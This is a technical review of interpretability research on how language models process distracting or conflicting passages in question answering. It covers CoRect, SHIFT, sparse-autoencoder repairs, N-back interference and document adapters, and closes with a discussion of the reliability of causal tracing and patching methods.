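The table gives the share of answers that exactly match the reference answer. NQ is Natural Questions. NQ-Swap replaces the true answer in each passage with a plausible alternative and counts that alternative as correct. CAD (context-aware decoding) changes only the model's final token probabilities, by contrasting runs with and without the passage.

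| Model | NQ: unmodified | NQ: CoRect | NQ-Swap: unmodified | NQ-Swap: CoRect | NQ-Swap: CAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 69.5% | 72.7% | 70.5% | 80.2% | 79.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | 68.7% | 71.2% | 60.7% | 79.3% | 80.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 46.3% | 56.3% | 44.5% | 70.4% | 65.7% |
| Llama-2-13B | 44.2% | 49.0% | 49.3% | 76.5% | 74.6% |

CoRect's largest gains are on NQ-Swap, where a higher score means that the model repeated more false statements. CoRect stops the model from overriding the passage, so a system that used it would make better use of a passage that corrects an error, but would also be easier to mislead with a planted false one.

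CoRect's gains don't establish that deep MLPs caused the errors. CAD doesn't modify the MLPs, yet it does about as well on NQ-Swap in three of the four models. CoRect's correction also pushes the residual stream towards the target token by construction, whatever caused the error. A negative value of m(l) · u(t) is weak evidence too, since an unrelated vector would give one about half the time. A useful control would add an equal push towards the target token after the last layer. If accuracy rose by as much, the choice of layers would not matter.

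Ma and colleagues also found that forcing the model to output the target token worked less well than correcting its states, so the benefit doesn't come only from choosing a good token. Their method identified over 70% of the layers where causal tracing showed interference with the correct answer. But recall alone is weak evidence, because flagging a random half of the layers would find about 50% of them.

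In contrast, an experiment by Jin and colleagues suggests that late-layer MLPs in GPT-2 XL do not override the passage. Zeroing their outputs had little or no effect on the answer's probability, including when the model answered from memory. If these MLPs were overriding the passage, zeroing them should have lowered the probability of the remembered answer. GPT-2 XL is much older than the models tested with CoRect, so both findings could be correct.

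### SHIFT

CoRect always favours the context, whereas the method that Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Shift*, propose can favour either source. SHIFT adds a gate to every MLP, which scales the MLP's output before it enters the residual stream:

g(i,l) = 2 / (1 + exp(−[w(l) · h(i,l) + b(l)]))

h(i,l) is the state just before the MLP at position *i* in layer *l*. A gate near 0 nearly switches the MLP off, and a gate near 2 doubles its output. Every gate starts at 1, which leaves the model unchanged. Training adjusts only w and b, about 147,500 numbers in Qwen3-8B, and rewards correct answers in the required format.

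A later version of the paper, which renames the method SPARK, describes how the training data was made. The researchers asked the model each question five times without a passage and treated any answer it gave at least three times as the model's belief. If the belief was right, they added a misleading passage and rewarded the model for keeping its answer. If it was wrong, they added the gold passage and rewarded the model for changing its answer.

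The misleading passages are called counterfactual, but they were chosen from search results that resembled the question and did not contain the model's answer. Some may state a false answer, while others are probably ordinary distractors, so the training mixes resistance to false answers with resistance to distraction.

The gates raised Qwen3-1.7B's average F1 score across six question sets from 56.0 to 67.0, and Qwen3-8B's from 75.1 to 75.9. F1 measures word overlap with the correct answer. Much of the smaller model's gain seems to come from formatting, since rewarding the format alone produced 57% of the gain on the three sets used to test each part of the method.

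In the same paper, CoRect raised the smaller model's average to 60.8 but lowered the larger one's to 61.0, so its benefits may not carry over to other models and prompts.

The gates also have to vary with the input. Training one constant setting per layer raised Qwen3-1.7B's average on the three sets only from 59.9 to 60.2. Simply turning down the deep MLPs is therefore unlikely to resolve both kinds of conflict.

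The trained gates moved furthest from 1 in late layers, which also had the most neurons whose activity differed between the two kinds of conflict. In Qwen3-1.7B, 61.7% of neurons in late layers differed, compared with 0.8% in early layers. This evidence is correlational, because the two conditions also differ in their questions, passages and required answers.

Two other studies suggest that models represent the conflict before the last layers, or at least in a form that is easy to change. In *Steering Knowledge Selection Behaviours in LLMs via SAE-Based Representation Engineering*, Zhao, Devoto and colleagues found signals of a conflict in the middle layers. *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?* (2026) reports that one fixed steering direction can push answers towards either source on several sets of simple factual conflicts. Neither result shows how an unmodified model resists a false passage.

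### Is a false fact screened late?

Late screening would mean that "Rome" gains support at the final position and deeper layers then remove that support. The table compares the evidence for each step.

| Study | Does the passage's answer reach the final position? | Does its support later decline? | Does blocking deep components restore it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ortu and colleagues | Yes, by logit lens | Two late heads lower it, but its overall lead grows | Slightly: disabling the two heads costs 3.5 points of true answers |
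| Jin and colleagues | Yes, by knockout | Not measured | Yes for memory heads, little or no effect for late MLPs |
| Ma and colleagues | Yes, by logit lens, but the tracked answer is correct | Its rank falls in 282 of 500 cases | Not tested by blocking; a correction towards the answer restores it |
| Li and colleagues | Not traced | Not traced | Not tested; trained gates change the MLPs' influence |

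None of the four studies demonstrates the whole sequence for a false passage that the model resisted. Ortu and colleagues come closest. Their intervention shows that late heads act against a false answer that has already reached the final position, but the model still favoured the false answer in 96% of cases. Jin and colleagues' experiment covers false passages that the model resisted, but its results fit a model in which "Paris" simply gathers more support than "Rome".

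A fall in rank isn't conclusive either, since "Rome" can drop from first to second place while its logit rises. The late drift of hidden states that Yeh and Li observed is also descriptive, and it involved relevant documents. A stronger test would be to disable the suspected deep components on prompts where the model doesn't give the passage's false answer, and check whether the logit for "Rome" rises. Comparing direct and total effects would help detect components that compensate for the disabled ones.

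### Do models trust the passage or their memory?

In the shortcut studies by Wadhwa, Ghosh and colleagues, models relied heavily on the passage, but the passages stated the correct answer. The results therefore don't show which source a model follows when the passage and its memory disagree, and they don't necessarily contradict the claim that deep layers favour memory. Ma and colleagues describe their 500 conflicts as error cases, in which the model didn't follow the passage, so their sample can't show how often this happens.

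Direct tests of false statements give widely varying results:

| Model | False statement | Passage's answer wins |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | "Redefine" and a sentence on various facts | 96% |
| GPT-2 XL | Sentence about a capital | 41% |
| Llama-2-7B | Sentence about a capital | 54% |
| Llama-2-7B | The same facts, rewritten as a document | 4% |
| Llama-2-7B | Sentence about an official language | 80% |
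| Llama-3-8B | NQ-Swap passage | 61% |

The studies use different measures. Ortu and colleagues compared the scores of two tokens, Jin and colleagues counted models' answers, and NQ-Swap requires an exact match. But the three Llama-2-7B results use the same measure and still range from 4% to 80%, so the type of fact and the wording of the passage can matter as much as the choice of model.

Familiarity probably explains part of this variation. *That's Deprecated!* (2025) reports that models resisted false statements about world capitals more than those about Olympic winners, on which they were less confident. Larger models also stayed closer to their parametric knowledge. Ortu and colleagues found a similar effect of model size, and that models favoured the true answer more often when the false one was close to it in meaning.

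A model can also rely heavily on the passage and still show a late preference for memory. Unmodified Qwen2.5-7B gave the passage's false answer on 70.5% of NQ-Swap questions. CoRect raised that to 80.2%, so in some of the remaining cases a small correction was enough to make the model give the false answer.

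## Can distractor content be removed after the model has read it?

If the name "Lindqvist" has reached the final position but remains separate from the other information there, deleting it should restore the answer "Varga". If the answer doesn't return, there are at least two possible explanations. The name may have become mixed with information the model needs, or the Library passage may already have changed other states, such as those at the question's tokens.

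A deletion is late if it acts only in the later layers, or only at the later tokens, after the model has processed the prompt and started to answer.

If deleting the distractor's content late in processing restores the correct answer, that content must still have been present in a separable form. This doesn't show that the unmodified model removes the content at that point. These experiments mostly use cases where the distractor did harm, so the model had evidently not removed enough of it.

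The repairs by Kukreja and colleagues don't test separability well. Replacing the whole final-position state discards everything in it, and masking intrusion heads stops them from reading the distractor at all. The consistency training by Huynh and colleagues changes the model's weights, so it can't show what the original model does.

### Sparse autoencoders

To delete one passage's content, an experimenter has to find it within the residual stream. A single number in a state vector rarely corresponds to a recognisable concept. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rewrites the vector as a combination of directions, called features, that may be easier to interpret. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, give the general form:

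z = f(h), ĥ = b + Dz

The encoder f turns the state h into a list z, usually much longer than h and mostly zeros. Each column of the matrix D is a feature's direction, and z states how much of each feature is present. The decoder uses them, with a constant vector b, to build an approximation ĥ. Training minimises the average of

‖h − ĥ‖² + λΩ(z),

where Ω penalises the use of many features at once and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

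An experimenter can then edit the features, changing z to z′. Because ĥ never matches h exactly, replacing h with the decoder's output would also introduce the approximation error. A cleaner edit adds only the difference:

h′ = h + D(z′ − z)

Information may still be present when a feature that represents it is inactive. Lamsiyah and colleagues note that an SAE may split one concept across several features, or absorb it into a more specialised one. If a "Lindqvist" feature fell to zero in a late layer, other features could still represent the name.

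### Lat-Defuse

Giannetti, Trappolini and colleagues (2026), in *The Mechanics of Interference*, use SAEs to correct errors caused by distractors. Their method, Lat-Defuse, searches for a small change to the features that would have led the model to the right answer. Each prompt places the gold passage between two hard distractors. The search starts at the first token where the model's answer differs from the correct one, and adjusts the features to favour the known correct token. The weights of the language model and the SAE stay fixed. In the Halden example, the method would adjust the features until "Varga" became more likely than "Lindqvist".

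The tests covered Gemma-2 and Llama-3 models on BioASQ (biomedical questions), Natural Questions and PopQA (questions about facts of varying popularity). They included only questions where distractors did harm, about 255 per model, and Lat-Defuse repaired up to 94% of these, so the result doesn't cover distractors that the model ignored.

The 94% also doesn't measure whether the feature changes harm answers to other questions. When the model already answers correctly, the search has no wrong token to correct, so detecting harm would require applying a fixed set of changes to every prompt, including those with harmless distractors. Lat-Defuse instead requires the right answer in advance, so Lamsiyah and colleagues describe the result as a capacity for repair under those conditions, which is different from finding and correcting errors independently.

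Giannetti and colleagues conclude that distractor interference is localised and that targeted edits can address it. Their repairs show that small changes in feature space can restore many answers. But because the search targets the correct token, it may succeed by adding support for "Varga" without removing "Lindqvist". A useful control would be to run the same search with an unrelated word, such as "Calculator", as the target. If that succeeded equally often, the 94% would mostly reflect the power of the search.

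Even an edit that seems to target the right information can work through a route that the model doesn't normally use. Lamsiyah and colleagues illustrate this with an example based on an argument by Makelov et al. (2024). It amounts to the following:

- The state consists of three numbers, and the output is the sum of the second and third.
- The state is (2, 0, 1) in one run and (0, 0, 0) in the other, so the outputs are 1 and 0.
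- The first number differs between the runs, but no later step uses it. The second could change the output but is zero in both runs. The third produces the actual difference.
- Patching the direction (1, 1, 0) from the first run into the second gives (1, 1, 0), and the output becomes 1.

The patch completely restores the output but leaves the third number, which caused the difference, unchanged. A feature edit could restore "Varga" in the same way.

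### Removing letters in a memory task

In *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory*, Gong (2026) deletes content that is much easier to define. In the N-back task, a model sees a series of letters and reports whether each one matches the letter N places earlier. With N = 2, the third letter in "t, k, t" is a match. A lure is a letter that matches the current one but appears at the wrong distance. It resembles the Library passage, which gives the right kind of information about the wrong building.

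Gong tested 15 models with 70 million to 14 billion parameters. At N = 2, they typically answered "match" to 79% of lures one place away from the target, compared with 4% of other non-matches. These errors could come from imprecise attention, where the model attends to the wrong letter, or from interference, where it attends to the target but other letters affect its decision. When the models missed a match, the most important heads usually attended to the target. Those heads attended elsewhere in a median of 16% of cases at N = 2 and 7% at N = 3.

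To test the interference account, Gong first averaged the residual-stream vectors for each of the 20 letters and subtracted the overall mean. The differences between letters span a 19-dimensional subspace. If U contains the directions of this subspace and μ is the mean state, the intervention on each non-target item is

h′ = h − ½ UUᵀ(h − μ).

It halves the part of the state that identifies the letter and leaves the rest unchanged, including most information about position. Gong measured the effect with d′, the distance between a model's responses to matches and non-matches divided by their spread, where 0 is chance.

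Halving the distractors' letter content raised d′ in 42 of 43 combinations of model and N, by a median of 0.60. At N = 2 and 3, the median false-alarm rate fell from 23% to 9%, while the rate of correctly detected matches hardly changed. Sharpening the attention of the top three heads raised d′ by only 0.05.

Removing a random subspace with the same number of dimensions changed d′ by −0.03. This control probably altered the model's state less than removing the distractors' letters did, since 19 random directions out of 512 or more contain little of any state. General disturbance is still an unlikely explanation for the gain, because removing the target's letter instead of the distractors' lowered d′ by 1.54.

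The effects also changed with model size. Replacing the outputs of the ten most important heads with their averages lowered d′ by about 1.6 in the smallest Pythia models but by only 0.21 in Qwen2.5-14B. Removing distractor content tended to help more in larger models. In Qwen2.5-14B, it raised d′ at N = 3 from 1.60 to 3.38, above the model's unaided 2.42 at N = 2. Gong infers that larger models spread the task over more heads while the interference remains.

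The evidence that larger models benefit more from removal is limited. The correlation between model size and the benefit of removal is 0.57 across 15 models, and the two largest models are both from the Qwen family. In Qwen2.5-14B, unlike in most of the smaller models, the top heads attended away from the target on 68% of misses at N = 2 and 51% at N = 3. The case for interference in that model therefore depends mainly on the removal result. The top heads may be a poor guide to where a larger model attends.

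The removal also starts early, at the input to the first layer, and acts on the distractors' own tokens at every layer. Because the halving repeats at each layer, little of the original letter content can survive beyond the first few unless later components write it again. The result shows that a model can answer better when its distractors become harder to identify, but not that the letter content remains separable after it has reached the position where the model selects its answer.

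In a test closer to late deletion, Gong followed an earlier method and removed a single letter-related direction at the answer positions. This raised d′ by a median of 0.11, about a fifth of the larger effect. The two tests differ in the number of directions removed as well as in position, so timing may not explain the gap.

Reading passages is a much less controlled task than N-back, which has 20 possible letters, each a single token, and the experimenter can estimate their directions in advance. A passage can contain any name, often split over several tokens, and its meaning depends on how the words relate to one another. The gold passage is also defined by what it states, not by its position as the right item in N-back is. A comparable experiment on the Halden prompt would blur the identity of "Lindqvist" while leaving the rest of the Library passage intact. As in Gong's test, someone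 would have to specify beforehand which passage to keep.

### Documents supplied as weights

The most direct comparison of early and late removal comes from a system that doesn't put documents in the prompt at all. Doc-to-LoRA converts each document into an adapter, a small set of changes to the model's weights. Derehag (2026), in *Doc-to-LoRA Analysis*, examines what happens when several adapters are active together. The prompt contains only the question, and the output of each MLP becomes

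z′ = Wx + Σ B(d)A(d)x + B(0)A(0)x, summing over the documents *d*.

W is the MLP's normal output matrix and x is the vector it receives. A(d) and B(d) are the two small matrices that make up document *d*'s adapter, and the last term is an adjustment shared by all documents. Since each document has its own term, an experimenter can switch off the distractors' terms at any layer or token and keep the gold document's term active.

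Gemma-2-2B reached an F1 score of 0.740 on SQuAD questions when given only the gold document. Adding seven distractors lowered the score to 0.198. Switching the distractors off only while the model wrote its answer raised it to 0.313, recovering 21% of the loss. Switching them off at the final position of the prompt as well raised it to 0.430, recovering 43%. Removing the distractors after the model had processed most of the prompt therefore recovered less than half of the loss.

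This suggests that the effect began while the model was processing the question. All eight adapters had changed the states of the question's tokens, and later tokens could still attend to the keys and values stored from those states, even after an adapter was switched off.

Another comparison helps identify what was lost. In one condition, all eight documents were active up to a certain point, and only the gold document was active after it. In the other, no document was active before that point.

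| Gold document acts alone from | F1, all eight active before | F1, none active before |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 4 | 0.708 | 0.724 |
| Layer 8 | 0.611 | 0.633 |
| Layer 13 | 0.466 | 0.480 |
| Final position of the prompt | 0.430 | 0.437 |

In the first three rows, the gold document takes over at a given layer for all tokens, while in the last row it takes over at a given token for all layers. The two columns are almost the same, so with eight documents, removing the distractors late works about as well as if the model had processed the earlier part with no documents. The distractors may do harm mainly by making the gold document's early contribution useless, rather than by causing lasting damage to other information. The similar scores don't prove this, because damage from the distractors could offset some benefit from the gold document.

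Derehag left all documents inactive while the model processed the prompt, then adjusted the stored keys and values to include the gold document's effect. The score was 0.569 instead of 0.437, which supports the idea that the question's tokens play a role. The adjustment was approximate because it didn't fully recompute the later layers.

The timing also depends on the number of documents. With sixteen, the model scored only 0.111 when the distractors were removed from layer 8 onward, compared with 0.633 when no documents were active before that layer, so the early layers did more harm than the loss of the gold document's contribution can explain. With eight, the harm built up more gradually. Derehag had predicted that the loss one third of the way through the layers would be at least half of the loss at two thirds, but it was only 36% to 37% of that loss in all three evaluations.

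The model's states contained information about which document was relevant. A probe, a simple classifier trained on those states, distinguished the gold document's adapter from the distractors' best around layer 8, where it ranked the gold document above a distractor about 85% of the time. Knowing the right document at that layer would allow a large repair, as the score of 0.611 shows. But with eight documents, the best trained correction method reached only 0.348, on a separate test set where the uncorrected model scored 0.200. Information that a probe can detect may still be hard to use for removing a distractor.

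The failure of late removal with adapters doesn't show that it would also fail for passages in a prompt. Adapters act on every token, whether or not their documents are relevant, while attention heads can give a passage in the prompt very little weight. When the same model received the documents as text, it neutralised most of the distractors, and its score fell only from 0.873 with one document to 0.849 with eight. With adapters, the score fell from 0.755 to 0.200.

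## How reliable are these localisation results?

If the model still answers "Varga" by nearly the same margin after the head that seems to suppress "Lindqvist" in the Halden prompt is disabled, the head may have been irrelevant, or other components may have compensated for its loss. Patching experiments have several problems of this kind, and some are more serious for ignored distractors than for harmful ones.

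### Self-repair

Self-repair occurs when later components compensate for a change made to earlier ones. McGrath and colleagues measured it in a 7-billion-parameter model by replacing the output of one layer at a time with that layer's output on a different prompt. When they did this to attention layer 18, for example, attention layer 20 increased its support for the answer. For the middle layers, this increased support and reduced suppression of the answer by late MLPs together restored about 70% of the drop in the answer's logit. A layer can therefore matter a lot even if removing it changes the output little.

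Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, tested single heads on ordinary text. They calculated

self-repair = change in the correct token's logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit but removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the difference of 0.3 is self-repair. Researchers found self-repair in models of several families and sizes, but the amount varied widely from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's own contribution, so removing the head improved the prediction. No fixed correction factor can therefore turn the effect of removing a head into a measure of its importance.

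This is a particular problem for research on neutralisation because one suspected mechanism, cancellation, is itself a form of compensation. In the earlier Halden example, disabling the cancelling head at layer 25 should lower the logit difference from 5.8 to 4.0. If later components offset 70% of that drop, the difference would fall only to about 5.3, and the experimenter might dismiss the head as unimportant.

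Researchers can distinguish cancellation from a backup by comparing the direct effects of later components before and after removing the head. The same comparison would show which components were masking the head's effect, and disabling them together with the head would show how large that effect is. Sharma and colleagues patched their filter heads as a group for a similar reason.

### A side effect of normalisation

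Some self-repair doesn't come from any head or MLP. Before computing the logits, the model divides the final state by a number S that is proportional to the state's overall size. Removing a head usually makes the state smaller, which scales up everything that remains. If S′ is the value after the removal, and no other component reacts, then

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) · original logit + (S/S′) · change in the head's direct effect.

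If the original logit is 20 and the ratio S/S′ is 1.02, the first term adds 0.4. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation makes up for about 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat this figure as rough.

The size of this side effect depends on how the experimenter removes the head. For one head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where it contributed most, the ratio exceeded 1 in 91% of cases when the replacement output came from other text, in 99% when it was an average output, and in all cases when it was zeros.

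The same formula applies to the logit difference. With a difference of 6, a ratio of 1.02 adds 0.12, so the scaling affects this measure less than it affects a single logit. It could still matter when an experimenter zeroes many heads together, as Niu and colleagues did with 36 and Zheng and Shi did with 80. Holding S at its original value would remove the scaling effect.

### Layers that correct each other in ordinary runs

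Layers also partly cancel each other's outputs even without an intervention. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared the vectors that different layers add to the residual stream, averaging over about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma, adjacent layers tended to write in partly opposite directions, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. The pattern was strongest in the first two thirds of the layers. If the two vectors were equally long, a similarity of −0.2 would mean that the later layer removed a fifth of what the earlier one added. Layers further apart showed no such opposition on average.

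The comparison is correlational, but Patrawala and colleagues also altered the strength of one layer's contribution and found that the next layer's correction changed accordingly.

A fall in support for "Lindqvist" from layer 15 to layer 16 is weak evidence of a distractor filter, because the model may correct any recent addition in the same way, including support for "Varga". The experimenter should measure the same change for the correct name and for a name in harmless text. Results from GPT-2 need extra care because much of the detailed evidence on suppression comes from that model family, which is one of the two where this pattern is absent.

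### When a fact has more than one path

Self-repair is a reaction to damage, but a model can also have several routes to the same answer from the start. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* searches for such routes in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, using 2,000 facts per model. The paper's method looks for the smallest set of layers that must process a subject, such as "Angela Merkel", before the model can name her mother tongue:

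1. Copy the subject's state at one layer into all higher layers, so that no further processing can take place there. Find the earliest layer at which the model still answers "German".
2. Run a second prompt about Bill Gates, whose mother tongue is English, and save the states at his name.
3. Return to the Merkel prompt and let only a chosen set of layers process her name, each passing its output straight to the next in the set. Give the skipped layers the Gates states, so that they can supply only wrong information.
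4. Starting from the input, skip as many layers as possible at each step while the model still answers "German".

A final search drops the limit found in step 1, to see whether deeper layers could do the same work.

| | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Last layer needed in the main path, on average | 4.6 | 8.0 |
| Main paths that skip at least one layer | 33.1% | 78.6% |
| Facts with a different, alternative path | 80.1% | 82.7% |
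| Last layer needed in the alternative path, on average | 13.9 | 18.1 |

The word "non-contiguous" in the title fits Qwen better than Llama, whose main paths skip only 0.7 layers on average. The alternative paths skip many more layers in both models.

Patching one layer at a time can miss this redundancy. If a second path is available, blocking the first may leave the answer unchanged, so the layers on both paths will look unimportant. Single-layer patching also can't show that a group of layers has to work in sequence. In Llama, inserting the state from the end of the main path into all later layers, while the earlier layers still received wrong information, failed to restore the answer for 44.5% of facts. For those facts, later tokens seem to also need information from earlier steps.

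The alternative paths may play no part in a normal run, according to the paper itself. Their measured depth also depends on the test. When the skipped layers received a copy of the last useful state instead of the Gates states, Llama's alternative paths ended at layer 17.7 on average rather than 13.9, while its main paths hardly changed.

These experiments concern facts recalled from memory, but a passage's influence could also be redundant. For example, information about "Lindqvist" could reach the final position both directly and through the question's tokens. Studies of distractors should therefore block routes both separately and together, and describe each result as the effect of the particular combination of routes blocked.

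### Rephrased prompts

Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026), in *KNOWLEDGEDEBUGGER*, present a tool for inspecting and editing models, and use it to test whether causal tracing gives the same layer for differently worded prompts. They traced these completions in GPT-2 XL:

| Prompt | Traced layer |
|---|---|
| "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of" | 16 |
| "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of" | 12 |
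| "The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in" | 20 |
| "The Space Needle is located in downtown" | 18 |
| "You can find the Space Needle in downtown" | 14 |

These are a few chosen examples, so they can't show how often rephrasing moves the result. Benz and colleagues say that the traces tended to fall in a similar region of the model and that firm conclusions would need a larger study. GPT-2 XL has 48 layers, so the Eiffel Tower results span about a sixth of its depth. That would be compatible with a claim about a broad band of layers, but not one about layer 16 in particular.

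For a distractor study, the obvious check is to write several versions of each question and passage, trace each version separately, and report how much the results vary. Averaging over many prompts doesn't replace this check, because the average can have a clear peak even when the peaks for single prompts are scattered around it.

### Mixed samples

An average can also combine cases in which the model reached its answer in different ways. Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, sorted the predictions of GPT-2 XL and two Llama 2 models into four groups:

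- exact recall of a fact
- confident answers based on surface cues, such as a name that sounds Swedish
- guesses that changed when the question was reworded
- ordinary text that didn't complete a fact

The traces differed between groups. For exact recall, restoring middle-layer MLPs at the subject's last token had a clear effect, as Meng and colleagues had found. The other groups showed no such peak, and for guesses and ordinary text, late layers at the final position had the largest effect.

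Saynova and colleagues then mixed predictions based on exact recall, surface cues and guesses in roughly equal parts. The average trace again peaked in the middle-layer MLPs, even though two thirds of the sample came from groups without that peak. They also examined the 1,209 facts that Meng and colleagues had used, and judged that 510 probably allowed the model to rely on surface cues. Wadhwa and colleagues and McGrath and colleagues used a set of the same size from the same source, so their results may also mix different kinds of prediction.

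If an experimenter averaged over harmful and ignored distractors, the harmful ones would dominate the map because they change the logit difference more. Readers might then think the map shows how models ignore distractors. Separate maps for the two groups would avoid this. Even the ignored cases may need dividing, because a model can answer "Varga" for reasons unrelated to the passages. Swapping the two designers' names in the prompt would help detect a preference for one name.

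### Does tracing show where to intervene?

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether the layer where tracing finds a fact is also the best place to change it. They traced 652 facts that the model GPT-J knew. For each fact, they then used the editing method ROME to alter the weights of one MLP layer so that the model would give a false answer, such as that the Autonomous University of Madrid is in Sweden. They repeated the edit at nine layers.

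Causal tracing results barely helped predict whether an edit would succeed. At layer 6, where edits are usually made, facts with stronger tracing effects were slightly harder to change (a correlation of −0.13), and at most other layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

Those percentages are less dramatic than they look because ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer except the last, so much of the variation probably comes from its failure there. But the conclusion doesn't depend on ROME alone. Across four editing methods and five versions of the task, tracing results never explained more than an additional 3.2 percentage points of the variation.

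Hase and colleagues suggest that tracing and editing serve different purposes, and Saynova and colleagues make the same point in defence of tracing. Tracing finds the states that carry a fact during a run, while editing finds weights that can override it, which may be in earlier or later layers. A poor editing result therefore doesn't disprove a trace, but this distinction doesn't fully explain the results. In one version of the editing task, which used the same noisy input as the trace and also aimed to raise the probability of the true answer, tracing still added only about 3 points.

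The reply also weakens repairs as evidence of where distractors do harm. If a change can override a fact at layers that don't carry it, a successful repair at layer 25 doesn't confirm that a distractor did its harm there. The same caution applies to CoRect's corrections in deep layers and to the replacement of final states by Kukreja and colleagues. A better test would apply the same repair at many layers and check, question by question, whether it works best where the trace is strongest.

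### States that never occur naturally

A patched run combines states from two prompts in a way that no single prompt might produce. If the final position comes from the clean run while the question's tokens come from the distractor run, later heads receive inputs that don't fit together. Rushing and Nanda warn that models never learned to handle such states and may behave erratically. They suspect that this causes some apparent self-repair. They recommend interventions that stay close to normal states, such as replacing a head's output with one from real text, and path patching instead of changing whole components.

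Patching a single direction within a state can also mislead, because the patch can restore the output through a route that the model wasn't using. The earlier three-number example, based on the work of Makelov and colleagues, shows how this happens. In a 2024 reply, Wu and colleagues object that Makelov and colleagues' definition of an illusion also covers some explanations that most researchers would accept. They attribute the practical examples of illusions to the way the directions were trained and tested.

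An experimenter can test for the dormant-direction problem by splitting the direction into parts, whichever side is right about the definition. In the three-number example, patching either the first or the second number alone leaves the output at 0, so neither carried the original difference. This test matters most for the feature edits by Giannetti and colleagues, whose search could use any route that favoured the correct token. Replacing a whole residual-stream vector avoids the problem, though it can still create an unnatural combination with other positions.

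Attribution patching adds its own error because its gradient estimates are accurate only if the output changes in proportion to the state. Garg and Beck tested this by moving the final position's state part or all of the way from its clean value to its value on a damaged prompt. The estimate was close when the state moved a quarter of the way. When it moved all the way in the last layer, the error was about 6 to 8 times as large on prompts the model got wrong as on those it got right. Estimated maps may therefore be less accurate for harmful distractors than for ignored ones, and a difference between the two maps could come from the method. Running real patches at the most important locations would show whether it does.

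### Larger models, longer prompts and longer answers

Most of the evidence about individual heads comes from open models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters, short prompts, and answers judged by a single token. Some studies used larger models. Sharma and colleagues found filter heads in a model with 70 billion parameters, but those heads select items from lists. Kukreja and colleagues replaced final states in a model of the same size, which doesn't show which heads did the harm. Garg and Beck included models with up to 32 billion parameters, but kept every prompt to 250 tokens or fewer.

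Results from small models may not hold for larger ones. Gong infers from the N-back task that larger models spread the same work over more heads. If so, a short list of intrusion heads would explain less of their behaviour.

Longer prompts may change the model's computation as well as add distractors. Patrawala and colleagues found that each additional 1,000 tokens of text before a token was associated with about one more layer that partly reversed the layer before it. This is a correlation in ordinary documents, but it is a reason to repeat short-prompt traces at realistic lengths. The long-context results by Gao and colleagues can't replace those traces because they rely on accuracy and attention scores.

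Causal tracing is also harder in models that reason before answering. Such a model may write "Lindqvist" in its reasoning, and later tokens can then attend to the name there. Blocking attention to the Library passage after that point would no longer block the name, and a trace that ended at the last token of the prompt would miss this route. An experimenter would have to trace the written reasoning as well, and compare runs whose reasoning soon differs in wording and length. Lee and colleagues showed that distractors can greatly reduce the accuracy of such models, but the cause can't be located from accuracy alone.

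### A checklist for claims about a layer

Someone who reads that a model neutralises distractors at layer 20 can ask:

- Did the model ignore these distractors, or did they change its answer? Did the passages state a false answer to the question?
- Does the claim rest on an intervention, or only on attention weights, projections and classifiers?
- Which positions did the experimenter change? A fading effect at the passage's own tokens is expected in any model.
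- Does the same pattern appear for a gold passage, or for harmless text of the same length?
- Did the separate scores for the correct answer and the distractor's answer both move as the claim predicts?
- If removing a component had little effect, did anyone check how later components reacted, or remove several together?
- How far does the layer move when the question or passage is reworded?
- Would the same repair work equally well at layer 10 or layer 30?
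- How large was the model, how long were the prompts, and did the test cover more than the first token of the answer?
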